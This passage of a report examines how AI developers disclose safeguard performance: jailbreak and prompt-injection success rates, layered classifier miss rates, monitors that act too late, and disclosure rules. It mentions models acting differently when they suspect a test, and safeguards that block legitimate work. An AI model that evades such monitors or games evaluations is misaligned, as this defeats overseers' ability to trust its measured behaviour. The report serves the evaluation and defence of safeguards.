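Developers use other denominators too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. If each session had 20 messages and the safeguards triggered on one message in each affected session, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of messages. Neither figure is an attack success rate, because both include harmless requests that the safeguards caught by mistake and leave out the attacks they missed.

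## What developers disclose and what a stack's figure needs

Most figures AI developers publish about their safeguards describe a single layer or compare a product with an earlier one. The table lists eight examples. They come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), VentureBeat's article on Claude Opus 4.6, and two research papers described earlier, on Google's Gemini and Meta's LlamaFirewall. The developers don't present any of these figures as a product of miss rates, so readers shouldn't assume the figures were calculated that way.

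| Published figure | What it describes | Attacks | Safeguards running | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5: cyber safeguards "comparably robust" to those on Claude Fable 5.1 | A product, compared with another | Not described with the claim | Cyber safeguards | A rate for either product |
| GPT-6 Astra: refuses 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks | One layer, the model | Fixed list | Only the model's own training | The share of the rest that the classifiers catch |
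| GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% success for prompt injection within 15 attempts | Astra with safeguards | Fixed list of 1,810 | "Safeguards-enabled", not itemized | Which safeguards were on |
| GPT-6 Astra: refuses 82.9% of dangerous biology requests | Assembled test | Test requests, no adaptation described | A "safeguarded configuration" | The number of requests, and how harmful the other answers were |
| Claude Fable 5.2: about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | A product in early use | None, since this is not an attack test | Fable's classifiers | The number of blocks, and how many were attacks |
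| Claude Opus 4.6: 57.1% success in computer use within 200 attempts | Model with safeguards | Repeated attempts | On, with a second figure (78.6%) for off | What each safeguard contributes |
| Gemini cyber probe: misses 2.4% of known jailbreaks and 42% of rewritten attacks | One layer | Prepared attacks | The probe alone | The joint miss rate with the other layers |
| LlamaFirewall: 1.75% success for prompt injection | Assembled test of two layers | Fixed list from one template | Both layers | The rate against an adaptive attacker |

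### Two different figures of 8.5%

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described its safeguards in three documents. *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rate. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59%. Only the system card gives a 95% interval, 88.4% to 94.4%, and explains that the testers attacked the model directly, without the classifiers that run in production.

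The 91.5% figure measures only the model's own refusals, which 8.5% of attacks got past. OpenAI's classifiers might stop nearly all of those attacks or hardly any, so the share that gets past all of its safeguards could be much lower than 8.5% or close to it.

The card also gives an unrelated 8.5% figure, for prompt injection. Gray Swan tested a safeguarded version of Astra on 1,810 prompt injections from its public competitions, and estimated that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases. In OpenAI's own prompt injection tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of queries, a failure rate of 0.21%. Someone quoting the card could therefore give a failure rate of 0.21% or 8.5%, a fortyfold difference, depending on the test and the number of attempts.

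The 91.5% also comes from prompts that other language models wrote to beat earlier GPT models, not Astra, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to do badly. On high-risk biology prompts from the same collection, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. Better training probably explains much of the gap, and half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. But the comparison favors Astra, because only the older models faced prompts written to beat them. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several messages, again with no classifiers running.

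OpenAI describes the results of automated attacks on the complete system mostly in words. Known cyber jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, produced no working exploits on a public benchmark. Searches for new techniques did find jailbreaks that obtained help with exploits, and OpenAI then added countermeasures. Part of this testing took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, which is a considerable effort, but readers can't calculate an attack success rate without knowing how many requests the testers tried and how many succeeded.

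SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, measured both kinds of error on a safeguarded version of Astra. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The 17.1% of dangerous requests it didn't refuse is not quite an attack success rate, because answers other than refusals vary in how risky they are, as SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol.

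The card also reports how well OpenAI's two-tier misuse monitor works with both tiers running. This is an improvement on the 2025 card for ChatGPT agent, which gave a separate rate for each tier, measured on different texts.

### Comparisons without a starting figure

Anthropic mostly describes its recent classifiers by comparing them with one another. It says the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1, and Help Net Security reports that it says the same of those on Fable 5.2. If both statements are right, the three products resist attacks about equally well, but their residual attack rates could all be 0.1% or all be 10%.

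The definition of an attack may also change between versions. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, but it now allows some searching for software vulnerabilities. When a developer permits something it used to prohibit, testers no longer count those requests as attacks, so the attack success rate can change even if the classifiers catch the same texts as before.

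Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those are the only two categories, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. But we can't tell from these figures how many of the removed blocks were mistakes. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 1,000 requests, of which 100 were attacks. Fable 5.2 would block 450 of the same requests. If those 450 include all 100 attacks, users have 550 fewer mistaken blocks and the classifiers miss no more attacks than before. If they include only 40, the classifiers now miss 60 more attacks. Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust, which favours the first case, but checking this would require miss rates for both versions on the same attacks.

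Figures for the model alone can also make a product look worse than it is. In Anthropic's tests in Claude Code and computer use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. Anthropic ran the tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the result describes only the model.

The Opus 4.6 system card from February 2026 is more useful in some ways than several later disclosures. VentureBeat reports that it gives prompt-injection success rates by product setting, by number of attempts, and with and without safeguards. Without safeguards, the success rate at 200 attempts was 0% in a restricted coding environment and 78.6% in computer use, a difference that a single percentage would have hidden.

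### What to publish with a rate

Readers need enough information to tell what a rate measures and to check how the developer calculated it. Each item in this list prevents a specific mistake.

| What to disclose | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| How the layers' verdicts combine, and in what order | Multiplying miss rates when two layers must both flag an attack |
| Thresholds and versions | Pairing a miss rate from a strict setting with a false-positive rate from a lenient one |
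| Counts of attacks by which layers missed them, on one common set | Assuming that the layers miss independently |
| Conditional miss rates | Judging a later layer by attacks that an earlier one already catches |
| The complete stack's rate against a described adaptive attacker with a stated budget | Taking an average over a fixed list as a measure of resistance to a search |
| Attack success with no safeguards | Crediting the classifiers with attacks that would have failed anyway |
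| Number of attempts allowed | Comparing a rate for one attempt with a rate for 15 |
| An interval | Reading no successes in a small test as no risk |
| False positives of the whole stack | Overlooking a low attack rate that comes from blocking ordinary users |
| What happens to escalated cases | Counting an attack as stopped when nobody has stopped it |
| Components that the layers share | Expecting one layer to cover a weakness it has in common with another |

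Developers rarely publish the most informative item, which is the number of attacks that produced each pattern of catches and misses across the layers. Two layers can produce four patterns, three layers eight, and five layers 32. From these counts, a reader can calculate every marginal and conditional miss rate and every correlation. If no layer changes the text, the reader can also work out how the same layers would perform as an any-block stack or an escalation stack.

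A developer usually can't get these counts from the logs of a live product. If a stack stops at the first flag, later layers never see the attacks that an earlier layer blocked. The logs contain the later layers' conditional results but not their marginal miss rates, so the developer can't tell whether the first layer is still needed. An escalation stack's logs are incomplete too, so the developer has to test every layer on every attack and record all the verdicts.

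A stack's figure needs the dates when its thresholds were in use, as well as their values. Anthropic has temporarily widened Opus 5.5's safety margin against jailbreaks while it works on its classifiers' false positives. A miss rate measured with the wider margin may not apply after Anthropic narrows the margin.

The version of the test matters too. Schneier quotes results in which attackers beat GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, while the figure in OpenAI's card is 27.0%. The two tests may have used different attacks or settings. Because the same model got such different scores, a reader can't use the 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra to say how much safer one is than the other.

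To find the success rate without safeguards, a tester needs the same model with the classifiers off. Anthropic sells something close to this, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Mythos uses the same underlying model as Fable but that Fable has stronger safeguards. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos's safeguards as more permissive, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Sending the same attacks to both products would therefore measure how much protection Fable's stricter safeguards add, but not how much the whole stack adds.

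A model may also behave differently when it seems to recognise a test. Suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the output of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model refuses more often in tests than in real use, a residual attack rate that relies on its refusals will be too low.

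Developers also need to explain what a block does. When Fable 5.2's classifiers block a request, Anthropic has another model answer it, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. This makes false positives less annoying, but an attack can trigger the classifiers and still get an answer. Testers should grade that answer before they count the attack as a failure.

Some flags come too late to prevent harm. OpenAI runs a monitor alongside Astra that looks for unauthorized actions by the model. OpenAI warns that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. For some API requests, the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the conversation automatically, and another interface doesn't have the monitor. A detection rate for such a layer is therefore not the share of harmful actions it prevents, and a rate for one interface may not apply to another.

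OpenAI reports that it trains Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, to "decorrelate" the safeguards. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment also worked separately, and their programs still failed on many of the same inputs. Running the model and the classifiers on the same attacks would show how much correlation remains.

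Developers should report two false positive rates, one for ordinary traffic and one for harmless requests that resemble attacks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity, and expects this to happen more often at launch than it ultimately intends. The warning is useful, but customers would need a rate to judge how often the safeguards might interrupt their own work.

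### A vague claim rewritten

Suppose a company advertises that its "independent layers of protection stop 99.6% of attacks". In its tests, one classifier missed 10% of attacks, another missed 12%, and the model alone answered 30%. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.36%. These numbers are all invented.

The company then runs both classifiers on the same 2,000 attacks.

| | Exchange classifier missed | Exchange classifier caught | Total |
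|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier missed | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Input classifier caught | 150 | 1,650 | 1,800 |
| Total | 240 | 1,760 | 2,000 |

An adequate version of the claim might read:

> We tested version 3 of our input classifier, version 5 of our exchange classifier and version 2 of our model, with the thresholds in use on 1 September. The input classifier runs first. Either classifier can block an exchange, and neither changes the text. We trained both from the same base model and the same written policy. On 2,000 distinct attacks that we had not used in training, the input classifier missed 200, the exchange classifier missed 240, and both missed 90. The exchange classifier therefore missed 45% of the attacks that got past the input classifier. The model answered 36 of the 90, a residual attack rate of 1.8% (95% interval 1.3% to 2.5%). With both classifiers off, 600 of the 2,000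 attacks succeeded. An outside team also attacked the complete product with an automated tool that had access only to our replies and could revise its prompt up to 200 times per request. The tool obtained harmful answers to 22 of 100 requests (95% interval 14% to 31%), 3 of them on the first attempt. With the classifiers off, it succeeded on 81. The stack blocked 0.3% of 50,000 ordinary conversations and 6.2% of 1,000 harmless chemistry questions. A block ends the conversation, and we assumed that human reviewers would catch nothing.

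The measured rate on the fixed list is five times the advertised 0.36%. Most of the difference comes from the classifiers missing the same attacks: 4.5% of attacks got past both, instead of the 1.2% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. The rest comes from the model, which answered 40% of the attacks that got past both classifiers, compared with 30% of all attacks.

Readers can also use the table to answer questions that the company didn't consider, without a new test. For example, if the company switched to blocking an exchange only when both classifiers flag it, the new stack would miss 350 of the 2,000 attacks, or 17.5%.

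The full statement is too long for an advertisement. A company could instead say that an automated attacker with 200 attempts per request got harmful answers to 22 of 100 dangerous requests, compared with 81 without the classifiers, and link to the full statement. That sounds much less impressive than 99.6%, which may be one reason companies don't publish such figures. But a customer who wants to know whether the product would withstand a determined attacker would learn far more from the shorter statement than from the 99.6% figure.

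### Whether disclosure helps attackers

The usual objection to disclosure is that details about a stack help people break it. OpenAI says its published account of Astra's safeguards is a summary of an internal report, and the account leaves out details that might help attackers.

The same card contains evidence for this concern. OpenAI gave outside testers feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the stack, and reports that this let them look for weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have. Its internal testers could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' policies, which made jailbreaks easier to find. An attacker would presumably benefit from the same information.

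But that information is about individual requests or the rules that the safeguards apply. Someone who learns that two classifiers both missed the same 90 of 2,000 attacks still doesn't know what any of those attacks contained. They do learn that the stack can be beaten, but OpenAI already concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

Other items on the list carry more risk. A breakdown by type of attack might show that requests in cipher get through ten times as often as anything else, and attackers would then know where to start. The name of a downloadable base model would let them practise on a copy. An exact threshold might help someone who can also see or estimate the scores. A developer could reasonably publish the total counts and give these details only to an independent tester. OpenAI has already said publicly that the second tier of its misuse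 monitor is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, one of its own models that anyone can download, and that disclosure is probably more useful to an attacker than a total would be.

Confidential testing can replace some public detail only if the public learns enough about the test. Four private organizations attacked Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI reports that none found a jailbreak that met its criteria. OpenAI explains what access the testers had and how it judged severity, which depends partly on whether a jailbreak makes the model less capable. But it doesn't give the number of attempts, which would hardly help an attacker. No successes in 50 distinct attacks would support only a claim that the success rate is below 6%, while none in 5,000 would support a claim that it is below 0.06%.

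At a minimum, an independent tester could publish the complete stack's residual attack rate with its uncertainty interval, the attacker's budget and the false-positive rate, and confirm that it had seen the counts by layer. Readers would have to trust the tester about those counts, but they would know that someone other than the developer had checked whether the layers fail together.

### Official guidance and European law

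The UK AI Security Institute's voluntary guidance, *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025), sets out five steps. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies its conclusion.

Two of these steps cover what the list above leaves out. The developer first has to say what harm it wants to prevent and who might attempt it, because a residual attack rate of 1.8% might be acceptable for insults and far too high for help with a biological weapon. The developer also needs a plan for reassessment, because people find new attacks after release and the developer changes its classifiers. The list is more specific about the third step, gathering evidence. A developer could follow all five steps by testing each layer separately and never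 find out how many attacks get past every layer, which a thorough test of the complete system would measure.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable ones) to evaluate their models, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. It doesn't specify a joint miss rate, a number of attempts or any other statistic. It also refers to testing "the model", while a classifier stack is part of the system around the model.

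The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and for reports on them to the EU's AI Office. It also provides for published summaries where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets developers leave out details that would weaken the safeguards if published. A developer could therefore give the AI Office its counts by layer, thresholds and shared components, and publish the complete stack's attack rate and false positives. The Code doesn't require this split, so a developer could instead submit a separate miss rate for each layer and leave the regulator to ask how they combine.
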